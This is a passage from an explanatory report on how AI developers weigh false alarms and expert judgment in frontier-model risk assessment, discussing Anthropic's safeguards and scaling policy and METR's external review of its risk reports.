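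Some developers accept the risk of a false alarm where the harm would be severe. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, although it had not shown that the model had crossed the threshold. The Responsible Scaling Policy of July 2026 commits the company to maintaining or improving those protections. It also suggests adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards. Starting with less demanding safeguards lowers F, the loss from a false alarm, so it makes sense to act on weaker evidence.

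For the most capable models, developers now rely heavily on argument and expert judgment. Anthropic says in the policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It therefore asks for "analysis and arguments making a strong case for safety" and leaves open how a developer makes that case. This lets experts use evidence that no benchmark contains, such as how staff use a model and which parts of their work still need a person. Anthropic admits that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

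Expert judgment needs calibrating too. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a survey of how staff used the company's models provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and noted that its earlier research had found it hard to get calibrated answers to similar surveys. A larger sample would not correct a misjudgment that most of the staff share. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could fully automate it. The July policy explicitly covers that possibility.

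Outside reviewers are less likely to share a company's assumptions, and METR's reading of the August report differed in an important way from Anthropic's public reading. But outside reviewers depend on the company for access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computation between capabilities and safety.
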